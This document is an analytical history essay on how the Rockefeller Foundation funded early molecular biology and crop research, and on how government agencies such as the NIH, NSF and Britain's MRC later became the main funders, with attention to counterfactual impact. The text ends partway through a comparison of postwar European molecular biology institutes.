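# When philanthropy starts a scientific field and governments take over the funding

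## Who paid for science before 1945, and what a handoff is

Several fields of science that governments now mainly fund started with private money. Molecular biology, the study of life's molecules, is the usual example. The Rockefeller Foundation, which John D. Rockefeller endowed from his oil fortune in 1913, funded the field from 1933, when the United States government paid for very little university biology. Another example is the crop research behind the Green Revolution, the steep rise in wheat and rice harvests in poorer countries from the 1960s. The Rockefeller and Ford Foundations funded that research first, and from 1971 donor governments joined them in a group now called the CGIAR. Admirers of philanthropy take these cases as evidence that a modest private sum, spent early, can attract a much larger public one, but historians are less sure. The disagreement now matters in practice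 for AI safety research, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, because philanthropists, governments and AI companies all fund it.

Foundations were never the largest spenders on research. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research, gave the figures in his 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued by the National Science Foundation, 2023). Industry and government together spent $140 million on research in 1930 and $309 million in 1940. Over the same ten years, spending by colleges and universities rose from $20 million to $31 million, while spending by independent research institutes fell from $5.2 million to $4.5 million. Industry and government thus accounted for about 90% of the spending in 1940.

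Little of that money reached universities. In *The Management of Science* (1976), the historian Robert Kohler distinguishes spending on research from patronage of it. Companies and government bureaux designed and carried out the research they paid for, and their main connection to academic science was hiring its graduates. The large foundations funded scientists employed elsewhere, so Kohler calls them the most significant patrons of American academic science, although others outspent them.

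The universities' $31 million came almost entirely from endowments, foundations and donations, according to the economist Paula Stephan (2015) in *The Endless Frontier*. The little federal money they received came mostly as contracts, under which the government buys a specified piece of work. The $31 million was worth about $513 million in 2013 prices, less than 1 per cent of what American universities spent on research in 2012. Foundations probably paid for more of it than a breakdown by source would show, because income from a foundation's 1925 gift to a university's endowment would count in 1940 as the university's own.

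Agriculture was the main exception. By 1945 Congress had supported research in the state agricultural colleges for more than 80 years, and Bush's report presented that support as the model for other fields. Health research had no comparable federal support. *Science Spawned by Foundations*, from CSPO, a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, puts Rockefeller medical spending in 1902 at more than $1 million and a 1904 federal appropriation for the government's Hygienic Laboratory at $50,000. (CSPO credits the Rockefeller Foundation, which did not yet exist, so the money must have come from Rockefeller's earlier giving.) Edward Tabor, writing on the origins of federal medical grants, says the Foundation provided two-thirds of all American funding for medical and public health research in 1934. That share looks high if the total includes drug companies' own laboratories, which were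 already substantial in the 1930s. But CSPO also ranks the Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation as the largest supporters of health research.

### Rockefeller money in the 1920s

Rockefeller money reached science through the Rockefeller Foundation and other boards. The General Education Board worked on American colleges, and the International Education Board spent heavily on the physical sciences from 1923. Kohler reports that $45 million went to the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, nearly all of it for buildings and endowment and most of it to a few major institutions. A gift of this kind is a capital grant, which means the receiving institution manages the money and decides what research to do with it.

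Research as such got almost nothing directly. The International Education Board granted $16 million for the natural sciences from 1923 to 1929, with 1.6 per cent going straight to research, and two institutions took 98 per cent of what it spent in the United States. The General Education Board put $12.2 million into the natural sciences, 1.1 per cent of it for research, and gave 98 per cent to nine institutions. Medical schools received $28.1 million between 1914 and 1932, but before 1929 only $60,000 went to medical research. (Those three sums add up to more than $45 million, and Kohler does not reconcile them with the total. The pattern is the same either way.)

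The boards gave this way because their officers wanted to "make the peaks higher", strengthening the best universities and leaving competition to improve or eliminate the rest. They also had reason to be nervous. Kohler recounts in *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (1978) that a federal commission had investigated the Foundation after a strike turned violent at a Colorado company in which the Rockefellers held an interest. A rich private body that answered to no electorate could easily look like a vested interest in disguise. If it paid for a laboratory building and let the university choose the experiments, nobody could accuse it of dictating the course of science. Few people on the boards favored grants to individual researchers in any case. In 1916 the Foundation turned down a $50,000 request for such grants, and leading officers of the 1920s regarded them as little better than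 charity for academics.

By the mid-1920s the universities had outgrown the method. The share of young Americans in college or university rose from 4.9 per cent in 1910 to 15.2 per cent in 1940, and the number of doctorates awarded each year rose from 615 in 1920 to 3,290 in 1940. Columbia's endowment was $69 million and Harvard's was $65 million, while the International Education Board had received $28 million in all. The large state universities received yearly appropriations equal to the income on an endowment of $100 million to $200 million. Raymond Fosdick, the Rockefellers' counsel, wrote in 1927 that in quantitative terms the boards' money "could scarcely affect the situation one way or another".

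The foundations were partly responsible for this. Their gifts had fed the growth, and the standards they insisted on had raised the cost of teaching and research, while their own endowments stayed fixed. They could now influence only a small part of the system. In 1928 Fosdick merged the boards into a single Foundation that would concentrate on research, particularly agreed projects by particular people. The older practice of capital investment continued for a few more years, accounting for two-thirds of the $11.9 million that the new Foundation spent on the natural sciences from 1929 to 1932.

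### Who chooses the research

The project grant, money for a named piece of research by named people, became the main tool of the new policy. In the Foundation's biology programme of the 1930s, such grants came to about $6,700 a year and usually ran for three years. Project grants are much harder for a funder to assess than capital grants. A trustee with a background in law or business can judge a university, but not a proposal to study proteins in a centrifuge. Programme officers, who are employees of the funder, therefore took over the choice of fields and grantees. Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist, held that post for the natural sciences from 1932.

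Under peer review, scientists from the field make the choice instead. They read the proposals in panels and score them, and the funder pays for those that score best. According to Stephan, the US government's medical research agency at first sent applications to eminent scientists, and by 1946 it had organised standing panels called study sections. Personal connections and interests could still affect the choice. In its early years, the National Science Foundation found panel members through what Stephan calls the old boys' network, and a member could have his own proposal before the panel.

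In theory, the heads of the big public agencies had the same opportunities as Weaver, but Kohler argues that peer review and the size of their budgets left them less discretion. A foundation officer can back a hunch that most of a field dislikes, which a panel drawn from that field will seldom do. So when a public agency takes over a field's funding from a foundation, the people who judge its proposals usually change too.

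### The public bodies

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American government funder of medical research. It began in 1887 as a one-room bacteriological laboratory on Staten Island, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Biomedical Research*, and Congress renamed it the National Institute of Health in 1930. A 1937 law created the National Cancer Institute, which joined the NIH in 1944, and introduced grants to outside scientists. The encyclopedia article *National Institutes of Health* describes those grants as the beginning of a fundamental part of the agency's work. The NIH now has 27 institutes and centres, and in fiscal 2023 it spent nearly 82 per cent of its budget on research outside its own laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026).

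The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for university research across most of the sciences. Bush proposed such an agency in 1945, and it opened in 1952. Its research account is about $7.18 billion for fiscal 2026, and about 80 per cent of its money goes to colleges and universities, as Joel Widder (2026) calculates in *IMHO*. Early plans for the agency drew on the practice of private foundations. Kohler judges that the first sketch, by Isaiah Bowman, was virtually a replica of the Rockefeller Foundation. Bush ignored most of Bowman's plan, but he also preferred grants to contracts in his own design.

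Britain's Medical Research Council, a public body, was already supporting individual researchers in the 1920s. Kohler compares its secretary, Walter Fletcher, with Weaver. Both directed research on a national scale at about the same time, Fletcher with public money and Weaver with private money. The British case is a reason not to assume that foundations always fund research before governments do.

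The US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the World Bank also matter for crop research, because both became donors to the CGIAR. President Kennedy's government founded USAID in 1961, and it was the main US foreign aid agency until the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025 and moved what was left into the State Department (Dawn, *Curtain falls on USAID after six decades*). Kenny and Collinson (2026) point out in *U.S. Foreign Assistance* that USAID's legal structure still exists, though they think the agency is unlikely to return in any similar form. Member governments own the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries for development.

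### What counts as a handoff

A handoff occurs when governments become the main funders of a field that foundations funded first, whether or not anyone planned the change. In American biology, a growing government agency replaced the Rockefeller Foundation without a deliberate transfer. By 1951 federal money had become the mainstay of basic medical research, and Weaver drew up a plan to move Rockefeller funds from molecular biology to other purposes. According to CSPO, he had advised against letting federal money become the mainstay and had badly wanted a different outcome.

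In crop research, by contrast, foundations built research centres and kept funding them after governments joined as donors.

A public agency may also start funding a single laboratory without changing how the rest of the field is funded. According to CSPO, the Rockefeller Foundation was the main initial funder of the Cambridge laboratory where Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the double-helix structure of DNA, and the Medical Research Council later paid part of the cost.

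A government can also adopt a field's name without funding its agenda. Suppose a foundation has paid for ten years of research on how a disease spreads, and a health ministry then announces a large programme under the same title but spends the money on treatments. The budget figures would look like a handoff, but the people who study how the disease spreads might be no better off.

A foundation can claim very different amounts of credit in these situations. When an agency develops alongside a foundation and later replaces it, the early private money may have done nothing to bring the agency in. When governments join an existing research centre, they are at least funding something the foundation made, though they might have built it themselves otherwise. When an agency adopts a single laboratory, that is good evidence that it valued the laboratory but weak evidence about the surrounding field.

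### Counterfactual impact

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funder. Suppose a foundation backs ten laboratories, and four of them make important discoveries, which the foundation lists in its annual report. Without the foundation, other funders would have supported three of those four laboratories, and their discoveries would have come two years later. Nobody would have made the fourth discovery. The foundation's impact is one discovery plus a two-year head start on three others, minus whatever the scientists would have found if the grants had not drawn them away from other work.

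A list of famous successes cannot measure a funder's influence. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, an almanac entry from an association of American donors, credits the Foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". Accounts like this start from the discoveries and work back to the grants, so they leave out the grants that led nowhere. They also don't separate a funder's influence from its skill in picking winners. Weaver looked for fields with some past success and for the best scientists in them, who were also the most likely to find money elsewhere, so the Foundation could have compiled an impressive list even if its grants had made no difference.

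Weaver saw part of the difficulty. In 1936 he conceded that a considerable part of the support so far had added to the quantity of research without changing its nature. But some lines of work, he wrote, "would not have occurred if this program had not been followed". That is the right kind of claim, but it is hard to check from inside the programme. Kohler gives a reason for caution. Bringing physics and chemistry into biology was a common idea by then, and geneticists, embryologists and physicists were all promoting it, although even a common idea can lack anyone willing to pay for it.

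A handoff raises two counterfactual questions, whether the field would have existed without the foundation and whether the government would have funded it without the foundation's earlier support. A foundation may have created a field but had no effect on the government's later decision to fund it. Or the field may have been going to emerge anyway, but the foundation's early grants made it easier for a government to take over by training researchers and building centres. We can't observe what would have happened in the 1930s without the Rockefeller Foundation, so the evidence has to come from comparisons with countries where a public council paid researchers just as early, or with fields that governments funded without earlier foundation support.

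## The view that foundations start fields: Rockefeller and molecular biology

People who believe that a foundation can start a scientific field usually cite Warren Weaver, who used much of the Rockefeller Foundation's science money to bring physics and chemistry into biology. In his 1970 autobiography, which Rees quotes in *Warren Weaver* (1987), he called the support "vital in encouraging and accelerating and even in initiating" molecular biology. Saying that the Foundation initiated the field is a stronger claim than saying that it accelerated it, because it implies that without the Foundation the field might never have existed, or might have been quite different, rather than just arriving some years later.

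The Rockefeller Foundation favours the stronger claim in a guide to building networks, which presents Weaver's work as the successful launch of a new field. Eric Gilliam, who writes the research-history newsletter FreakTakes, goes further in a May 2026 essay, calling Weaver the greatest scientific grant funder of all time and crediting him with having "funded molecular biology into existence".

There is a good case for this view. In the early 1930s biologists' main instrument was the optical microscope, which could not show molecules. Physicists and chemists could work at that scale, but they belonged to other departments, and a young physicist who took up biology might never find a permanent job. The Rockefeller Foundation had about $2 million a year for the natural sciences, which Rees calls a large percentage of the money then available for research in the United States. It could also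 let one officer pursue an idea for decades. A funder that needed results in three years would have given up. Gilliam says that many key experiments failed or barely worked in the first five years, and that in 1948 the physicist Leo Szilard was still asking whether the field was too young to enter.

### From forestry to molecules

The Foundation could easily have funded something else. In September 1930 Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist, took charge of the natural sciences and proposed to develop the basic science behind agriculture and forestry. He resigned the following August. Max Mason, the Foundation's president and a mathematical physicist, then turned to his former student Weaver, who chaired the mathematics department at the University of Wisconsin. Kohler attributes the choice of field to historical contingency. That helps Weaver's case a little, because under another director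 the Foundation might not have funded this kind of biology.

Weaver warned the trustees that he had no training in biology. He had also wrongly dismissed quantum mechanics as a passing fad. But he was sure that the next striking advances would come in biology, and that biologists would need the methods and machines of physics to make them.

His first detailed plan, in the autumn of 1932, was much broader than molecular biology. It covered the earth and atmosphere, genetics, quantitative psychology and the "vital processes" of living things, with smaller sections on the structure of matter, colloids and probability. Mason struck out psychology and all the smaller sections, and the trustees dropped earth science in 1934 after a few small grants. That left the physics and chemistry of vital processes, including genetics. Until 1933, officers had looked mainly for scientific leaders. That year's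 programme statement had them pick fields first and then look for leading people and institutions within them, since otherwise the money might "lose significance through scattering".

Weaver later gave a tidy reason for choosing biology, in an essay for the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958*. He wrote that physicists had first learned to solve problems with two variables, such as how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume. They had then learned to handle millions of variables at once by statistics. Nobody can follow one ball among millions on a huge billiard table, but a physicist can calculate how often the balls hit the rail. Problems of "organized complexity" lay between these extremes, with a moderate number of factors that all depend on one another. One example was why a salamander can regrow a limb when a man cannot. Weaver argued that physics would keep advancing without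 special funding, so the question was whether it was the right time to stimulate work on the harder problems of life.

This is sound counterfactual reasoning, but Weaver adapted it from a paper published in 1947. He was much more excitable when he addressed the trustees in February 1934. He asked whether science could breed "superior men", bring sex under rational control, cure the disorders of the glands and "rationalize human behavior". The historian Lily Kay later built a critique of the programme on its ambitions for social control. The Depression explains some of this, because many people blamed physical science for unemployment and there was talk of a moratorium on research. Weaver presented his programme jointly with that of Alan Gregg, who ran the Foundation's medical sciences and wanted to make psychiatry scientific. They called the joint effort "psychobiology". Kohler thinks the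 arrangement gave Weaver's basic science the protection it needed, because the trustees could see it as groundwork for something useful.

The trustees were nervous. The Foundation's securities had yielded 6.59 per cent of their book value in 1929 but only 4.21 per cent by 1933, and one trustee complained that its work had become "an investment in remote futures" while civilisation was in danger. They appointed a committee to review all its work under Raymond Fosdick, who had designed the 1928 merger. Simon Flexner, the director of the separately endowed Rockefeller Institute for medical research, advised against Weaver's programme. He said that physical and chemical methods were general tools, hardly a new programme, and that the promise of grants would tempt scientists away from the questions that interested them. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School and a trustee, expected no quick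 solutions. He thought knowledge would accumulate slowly and might be profoundly important in a few decades.

Edsall's forecast was good, and Fosdick followed his advice to keep the programme and choose projects more strictly. Flexner's point about temptation is harder to dismiss, because Fosdick himself admitted that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, "plenty of institutions" would become enthusiastic about it. Some of Weaver's grantees gave up other work to do what he funded, and nobody has measured what was lost as a result.

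By 1937 Fosdick was president, and he moved hormones, nutrition and sex biology to Gregg's division. Weaver was relieved, since those subjects had gone out of fashion, and promptly asked for organic and physical chemistry in exchange. The Foundation's annual report for 1938 opened its natural science section with sixteen pages headed "Molecular Biology", which Rees believes was probably the first use of the term. So the concentrated bet that Gilliam admires took about five years to emerge, and it owed much of its focus to Mason, the trustees and the Depression. Kohler thinks the shortage of money helped by removing interests that would have distracted Weaver.

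### The search for scientists and the new instruments

The financial crisis of 1933–34 also shaped the form of the grants. Weaver had hoped to rely on money that universities would hand out through their own research committees. The crisis ended both that plan and the scattered small grants of $100 to $1,000, leaving him with the medium-sized project grant. This turned out to suit him, because universities paid the overheads, a physicist and a biologist could share one grant, and officers could discreetly influence the work before agreeing to fund it.

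Finding physicists and chemists willing to move into biology took more effort. The few who already worked on biological problems had no common organisation. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, Weaver and three full-time officers made 531 visits to 312 laboratories in the United States and 17 European countries in the programme's first three years. They filled notebooks with what they saw and tried to persuade researchers, one by one, that they could make the most new discoveries in biology.

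By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects, 31 of them in the United States. Sixteen were in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in hormones and nutrition and six in genetics. Many of the projects depended on new instruments. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research*, Weaver thought these tools served three purposes: separating, identifying and seeing.

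The ultracentrifuge separates large molecules by spinning a solution so fast that they sink through the liquid at speeds that depend on their size and shape. Chemists can use it to sort proteins and estimate their weights. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the Swedish chemist The Svedberg money to develop the machine for biochemistry, and also paid for several of the first ones in the United States.

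Isotopes helped with identification because two isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ in mass, and some are radioactive. An experimenter can put an unusual isotope into a food molecule, feed it to an animal, and trace the labelled atoms to find out where the food went. Niels Bohr, George de Hevesy and August Krogh had a grant in Copenhagen to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. At Columbia University, Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists had a grant to work with heavy water, which contains the heavier isotope of hydrogen. Kohler singles out the isotope work of Hans Clarke and Rudolf Schoenheimer as particularly successful.

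X-ray crystallography was the important method for seeing molecules. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots, from which a crystallographer can work out how the atoms are arranged. Weaver especially favoured William Astbury, who applied the method to the very large molecules found in living things. Linus Pauling at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) was another major grantee, for work on chemical bonds and then on biological molecules. Rockefeller grants also bought X-ray equipment for the Cambridge laboratory of James Watson and Francis Crick, and Philanthropy Roundtable calls that equipment central to the mapping of DNA.

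Other grantees were biologists from the start. The geneticist George Beadle received support for his early work with Boris Ephrussi and again in the early 1940s, when he and Edward Tatum studied how genes control cell chemistry.

### What share of the money

Gilliam says, without giving a source, that about 80 per cent of the division's budget went to molecular biology for some two decades before Watson and Crick's discovery in 1953. The sums that Kohler and Rees report allow a rough check of this figure.

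| Period | Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–32 | All natural sciences | $11.9 million | Kohler |
| 1929–32 | Grants to individual researchers, within that total | $368,000 (3 per cent) | Kohler |
| 1932 | All natural sciences, per year | About $2 million | Rees |
| 1933 | First five project grants in Weaver's division | $185,000 | Kohler |
| 1934 | 39 projects at the average of $6,700 a year | About $260,000 a year | Calculated from Kohler |
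| 1932–59 | Experimental biology | About $90 million, or $3.3 million a year | Weaver, in Rees |

The project grants of 1933 and 1934 come to only about a tenth of a budget of $2 million a year. Fellowships and committee grants would raise biology's share, and the Depression had probably cut the total budget. But the Foundation was also paying to wind up its programmes from the 1920s, and that expense peaked in 1934–35. Gilliam's figure of 80 per cent seems unlikely to hold for those years unless it covers only new commitments.

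Gilliam's figure is also doubtful for the last years before 1953. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's history of the physics grants, the Foundation concentrated its science funding on plant breeding and crop science from the 1940s. A second history from the Center places the agricultural programme inside Weaver's division. For the figure to hold until 1953, all the agricultural spending would have had to fit into the remaining fifth.

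The share also depends on what counts as molecular biology. Of the 39 projects in 1934, 22 (56 per cent) were in biochemistry, biophysics or genetics. The other 17 belong to "experimental biology", the name the trustees preferred, and a reader today would not call all of them molecular. Weaver's $90 million is also a total for experimental biology, and it runs to 1959. A share of 80 per cent is believable for experimental biology in the late 1930s, after the trustees had cut nearly everything else, but it looks too high for molecular biology over twenty years.

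### Fifteen laureates out of eighteen

Gilliam's other figure is that 18 Nobel Prizes had gone to molecular biology by 1965, 15 of them to people the Foundation had funded. It comes from a count that Beadle made in the late 1960s, which Weaver reported because he wanted some objective support for his belief in the programme. Beadle found 18 laureates between 1954 and 1965 who had been involved in some aspect of molecular biology. Fifteen had received Rockefeller assistance, on average more than nineteen years before the prize.

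Beadle was therefore counting people, but Gilliam reports his figure as a number of prizes. Up to three scientists can share a prize, as Beadle, Tatum and Joshua Lederberg did in 1958. The Nobel committees awarded only 24 prizes in chemistry and medicine in those twelve years, so 18 for molecular biology would have been three-quarters of the total. Beadle was himself a laureate and a Rockefeller grantee, and he presumably included himself in the count. That was not improper, but it means that someone friendly to the foundation decided who worked on molecular biology and what qualified as assistance.

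Weaver thought the nineteen years between grant and prize mattered more than the fifteen laureates, because the gap showed that the Foundation had not simply backed scientists who were already famous. He had a point, but part of the gap is the time the Nobel committees took to award the prize. Beadle and Tatum did their joint work in the early 1940s and received the prize in 1958, so a grant made just as they began would have preceded the prize by about sixteen years. The time from grant to discovery would be a fairer measure.

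Beadle's fifteen may include Pauling, whom others at the Foundation had found before Weaver arrived. Pauling won the chemistry prize in 1954, the first year of Beadle's range. He had held a Rockefeller-funded fellowship at Caltech in the 1920s, and Mason gave him a grant in 1930. The sums could also be small. Philanthropy Roundtable lists Herbert Gasser, a 1944 laureate, among the Foundation's successes because of $3,000 awarded in 1934, when he was a professor at Cornell. He became director of the Rockefeller Institute a year later.

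The bigger problem is that Beadle's count has no comparison group. Suppose Rockefeller money reached 500 promising scientists and missed 500 equally promising ones. Fifteen laureates in the first group and three in the second would be strong evidence that the money helped. But if the money reached 1,500 and missed 300, the same fifteen and three would mean that one scientist in a hundred won a prize in each group, and the grants would have made no visible difference. The second case is plausible. Over thirty years, the Foundation's fellowships through the National Research Council alone supported more than 1,000 people, and young scientists had few other sources of money.

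So we cannot tell from the Nobel count whether the Foundation made these scientists successful or picked ones who would have succeeded anyway. Scientists who changed fields provide better evidence. The physicist Max Delbrück wrote to Weaver in 1967 that without Rockefeller encouragement in 1937, and support through the mid-1940s, he would "hardly have been able to make my contributions to biology". Rees considers this among the most persuasive of the tributes, but warns that all such comments are hard to assess. Delbrück was writing to a former patron, and nobody can be sure what he would have done without the support. Still, his claim was specific about when the Foundation helped him, and he had clearly moved from physics to biology. He won a Nobel Prize in 1969, too late to appear on Beadle's list.

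Kohler makes a similar case for biochemistry as a whole. Few of Weaver's grantees in that field were biochemists in the usual academic sense, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent. Weaver preferred physicists, organic chemists, physiologists and even mathematicians. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and many of them had come out of the programme. A panel of the discipline's senior figures would probably have spent the money differently. Pauling would have been a great chemist without Weaver, but he might not have worked on proteins. In 1936 Weaver named him among the best examples of the programme's deeper influence.

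This is stronger evidence that the Foundation accelerated molecular biology than that it initiated the field. García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011) summarises a critique by the historian Pnina Abir-Am, who accepts that the Foundation accelerated the field but rejects the claim that it initiated it.

### An extremely young field, or three established ones

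Gilliam reduces Weaver's method to "true specialization in an extremely young field". But Weaver seems more cautious in his internal reports, as Kohler describes them. His ideal area for investment had obvious potential and had already seen some success. It should not be so poor that it needed large sums before anything happened, or so well funded that more money would add little.

Weaver applied this test to one subject after another. Experimental embryology was small and healthy, but he thought the new techniques would not help it much for some time, so he let it stay small. Nutrition already had money from government agencies and drug companies, so he paid only for the biochemistry of vitamins. He had the highest hopes for biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics. All three were established disciplines with clear problems, good laboratories, a supply of recruits and a record of results.

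Biophysics was a young field with no agreed problems or methods, few leading figures and hardly any university departments. In 1938 Weaver called it "an orphan subject" and noted that able young physicists hesitated to enter it because there was so little chance of a permanent job. Building it up would have meant endowing chairs, constructing laboratories and training people systematically, which the Foundation was unwilling to do. When a new foundation asked about opportunities, Weaver recommended biophysics to it, provided the new foundation had faith and patience.

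This is awkward for Gilliam, because on his account we would expect Weaver to seize this kind of opening. Gilliam could reply that molecular biology was younger still, since it had no name until 1938 and Szilard thought it risky ten years later. That is true of the combination of new physical techniques with old biological problems, but most people who tried it worked inside established disciplines, and a biochemist whose ultracentrifuge experiment failed could still work as a biochemist. Kohler adds that the combination was almost certain to produce new and often striking results. Edsall saw no such certainty in 1934, so Kohler may be judging with some hindsight. Even so, the risk was smaller than the phrase "extremely young field" implies.

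Gilliam also says that Weaver hardly diversified. That is fair of his theme, but within it he spread modest grants over dozens of projects in several disciplines and on two continents, and no single failure could have ruined the programme. Weaver also had to defend the work in reviews in 1934 and 1938, so the trustees did not simply trust him and wait. He owed a good deal to Fosdick, who kept the policy steady when one trustee wanted to move a large part of the money to a study of crime.

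### Leaving the field

The programme is usually said to have ended in 1951. According to the Archive Center, rapid progress had drawn in government and industry on a larger scale. Weaver's plan to withdraw fits his rule about diminishing returns, because once others were paying, a Rockefeller grant in biochemistry might only replace money the scientist could get elsewhere. A grant in agriculture could do more, because plant breeders could use the new biology to fight hunger and had far less support in poorer countries.

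The Archive Center reports that the war also left the Foundation wary of research whose uses it could not control, because Rockefeller money had supported physics that contributed to the atomic bomb. Fosdick wrote in 1947 that "physics and chemistry and engineering have no answers for us" on the supreme question facing his generation. Government money made it easy for the Foundation to leave basic research, but after the bomb some people there may have wanted to leave even without it.

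The Foundation withdrew from the field more slowly than the date suggests. Neither its guide nor the Archive Center gives year-by-year figures for the decline, but the *Annual Report, 1958* still has separate headings for genetics, biochemistry and biophysics. The Foundation's president, Dean Rusk, wrote in the report's introduction that the emphasis on the life sciences "continues to characterize" the science programme. Weaver's $90 million also includes grants up to 1959. Gilliam therefore overstates the shift in describing Weaver as moving all his chips to agriculture.

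For 1958, the report still lists 13 individual grants under the three headings, apart from smaller ones grouped together. At least ten went to institutions outside the United States, and none went to an American university. Oxford received money for crystallography, Brussels for electron microscopy and São Paulo for the genetics of fruit flies. The Foundation seems to have withdrawn mainly where the American government had begun funding research, and to have kept paying in countries where public money was scarcer. If so, the handoff happened largely in the United States, although the programme had been international from the start.

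In 1958 Weaver was both a Rockefeller vice-president and a member of the National Science Board, according to the National Science Foundation's *National Science Board, Staff, Committees, and Advisory Panels* (1958). Rees quotes Kohler as saying that the style of the Rockefeller programmes played a significant role in shaping how federal science agencies worked after the war. Kohler's claim is about how the government gave grants and doesn't explain why it decided to pay for so much research.

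The Foundation spent a growing share of its science money on crops, above all on the programme it had begun in Mexico in the 1940s. In 1984 it returned to molecular biology, this time to study rice, a staple for much of the world that plant scientists understood less well than other major crops. No one had yet made a DNA map of it. The Foundation persuaded some reluctant laboratories to work on rice, and they had a map by 1988. During the 1990s Japan and the United States undertook full-scale projects to sequence the rice genome, and the Foundation ended its rice programme in 2000.

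## The view that governments came for their own reasons: science budgets after 1945

Some historians think the Rockefeller Foundation's grants had little to do with later government funding. They argue that the Second World War persuaded politicians that a country's security depended on its scientists, and that the Cold War and the economic growth of the 1950s sustained this funding. Nearly every science had public funds by about 1960, so in their view molecular biology would have had them too, whatever Weaver did in 1933. They think much richer funders overtook the Foundation without any handover of the field.

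The dates fit this view. According to the historian Susan Wright, whom García Deister cites, private foundations were the main source of money for biology in the United States and its allies between 1907 and 1945. After the war, research was normally paid for by government grants with specific goals, and foundations became minor funders. Wright's dates fit the United States better than Britain, where the Medical Research Council (MRC) was already paying researchers in the 1920s, but public spending on science grew enormously in both countries after 1945.

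### The American budgets

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded $142,000 in grants in fiscal 1945, about half of what it had awarded in 1940. Wartime medical research had gone through a separate office under Vannevar Bush, and in 1946 the NIH took over many of that office's unfinished contracts. According to the NIH (1998) almanac, NIH grants then rose almost every year, with small dips in 1952 and 1964.

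| Fiscal year | NIH grants | All NIH appropriations |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | $0.14 million | $2.8 million |
| 1947 | $4.0 million | $8.1 million |
| 1950 | $28.1 million | $43.5 million |
| 1955 | $40.4 million | $67.1 million |
| 1957 | $101.1 million | $147.8 million |
| 1960 | $243.5 million | $331.9 million |
| 1965 | $589.3 million | $773.1 million |

Weaver's spending on experimental biology averaged $3.3 million a year from 1932 to 1959, and annual NIH grants passed that figure in 1947. By the end of fiscal 1951, the year Weaver planned his withdrawal, the NIH had awarded $92.9 million since 1938, slightly more than the $90 million his programme spent in 27 years. The NIH awarded more than that in 1957 alone.

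The comparison somewhat overstates the government's contribution, because NIH grants covered all of medicine and also paid for training and buildings, and because prices rose by about three-quarters between 1945 and 1965. But if only a tenth of the NIH's grants in 1965 went to the sort of biology Weaver liked, that would still have been $59 million, about eighteen times his yearly average before adjusting for inflation.

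The National Science Foundation started later. Its budget grew from about $3.5 million in fiscal 1952 to $40 million in 1958, and then Congress more than tripled it to about $134 million in 1959. By 1965 it was about $420 million. The 1959 jump followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, which is good evidence that the Cold War mattered. The NIH's sharpest rise of the 1950s came in fiscal 1957, when its grants more than doubled. That fiscal year ended three months before Sputnik, so Congress must have had other reasons for the increase, most likely medical ones.

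A foundation's example doesn't seem necessary to explain any of this growth. Weaver sat on the National Science Board in 1958, but Congress would very likely have responded to Sputnik without him.

### Britain and the "physics of life"

Soraya de Chadarevian's *Designs for Life* (2002), a history of molecular biology built around one Cambridge laboratory, makes the most detailed case that the British government had its own reasons for funding science. British scientists came out of the war with great prestige because the public believed that radar had saved the country from invasion and penicillin had saved thousands of wounded soldiers. Scientists told politicians that reconstruction would need them as much as the war had, and the politicians agreed. In the early and mid-1960s the government's civil science budget grew by an average of 13.5 per cent a year in real terms, fast enough to double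 in five and a half years.

The war also affected which kind of biology got the money. Nuclear physics had produced a terrible weapon, and a "physics of life" that might help medicine was an attractive peaceful use for the same techniques. Scientists called this work biophysics. Its main patron was the MRC, whose funds and authority had grown with its part in the war effort. Some biophysicists studied the effects of radiation on the body, while others recorded signals in nerves and muscles with devices that came out of radar research. Still others used X-rays, and later computers, to work out the structure of large molecules. In 1947 the MRC set up units at King's College London, the atomic research establishment at Harwell and in Cambridge.

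All of this work had prewar roots, some of them in Rockefeller grants. But Weaver had declined in 1938 to build up biophysics as a field. In 1947 a British public body was doing so, partly because of the atomic bomb.

British scientists also took up the name "molecular biology" late, nearly twenty years after the Rockefeller Foundation put it in its annual report. According to de Chadarevian, the Cambridge unit adopted it in 1957, when it needed new allies for a bigger laboratory and the word "biophysics" was losing its appeal. At about the same time John Kendrew, one of the unit's founders, took over a planned *Journal of Molecular Biophysics* and renamed it the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Until then, much of the research that molecular biologists later claimed as their own, including Watson and Crick's work on DNA, was called biophysics.

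### Four institutes in five years

Bruno Strasser's *Institutionalizing Molecular Biology in Post-War Europe* (2002) compares plans for institutes of molecular biology in Cologne, Cambridge, Paris and Geneva, which scientists sent to their national agencies between 1957 and 1962. Covering four countries is useful because in a single country the new institute and the bigger budget might have arrived together by coincidence. All the agencies had been growing fast. The table gives Strasser's totals and the yearly growth rates they imply, and adds the NIH for comparison.

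| Agency | Growth in budget, 1952–62 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 8-fold | 23 per cent |
| Germany | 6-fold | 20 per cent |
| France | 5-fold | 17 per cent |
| Britain (MRC) | 3-fold | 12 per cent |
| United States (NIH) | 13-fold | 30 per cent |

The four European cases each had an agency with a lot of new money, although the countries had been through very different wars. Germany had lost and Switzerland had stayed neutral, yet the Swiss budget grew fastest of the four. Cologne and Geneva don't fit the common assumption, mentioned by de Chadarevian, that molecular biology grew almost entirely in Britain, France and the United States, or the suggestion she also mentions that those countries' economic strength was an important reason.

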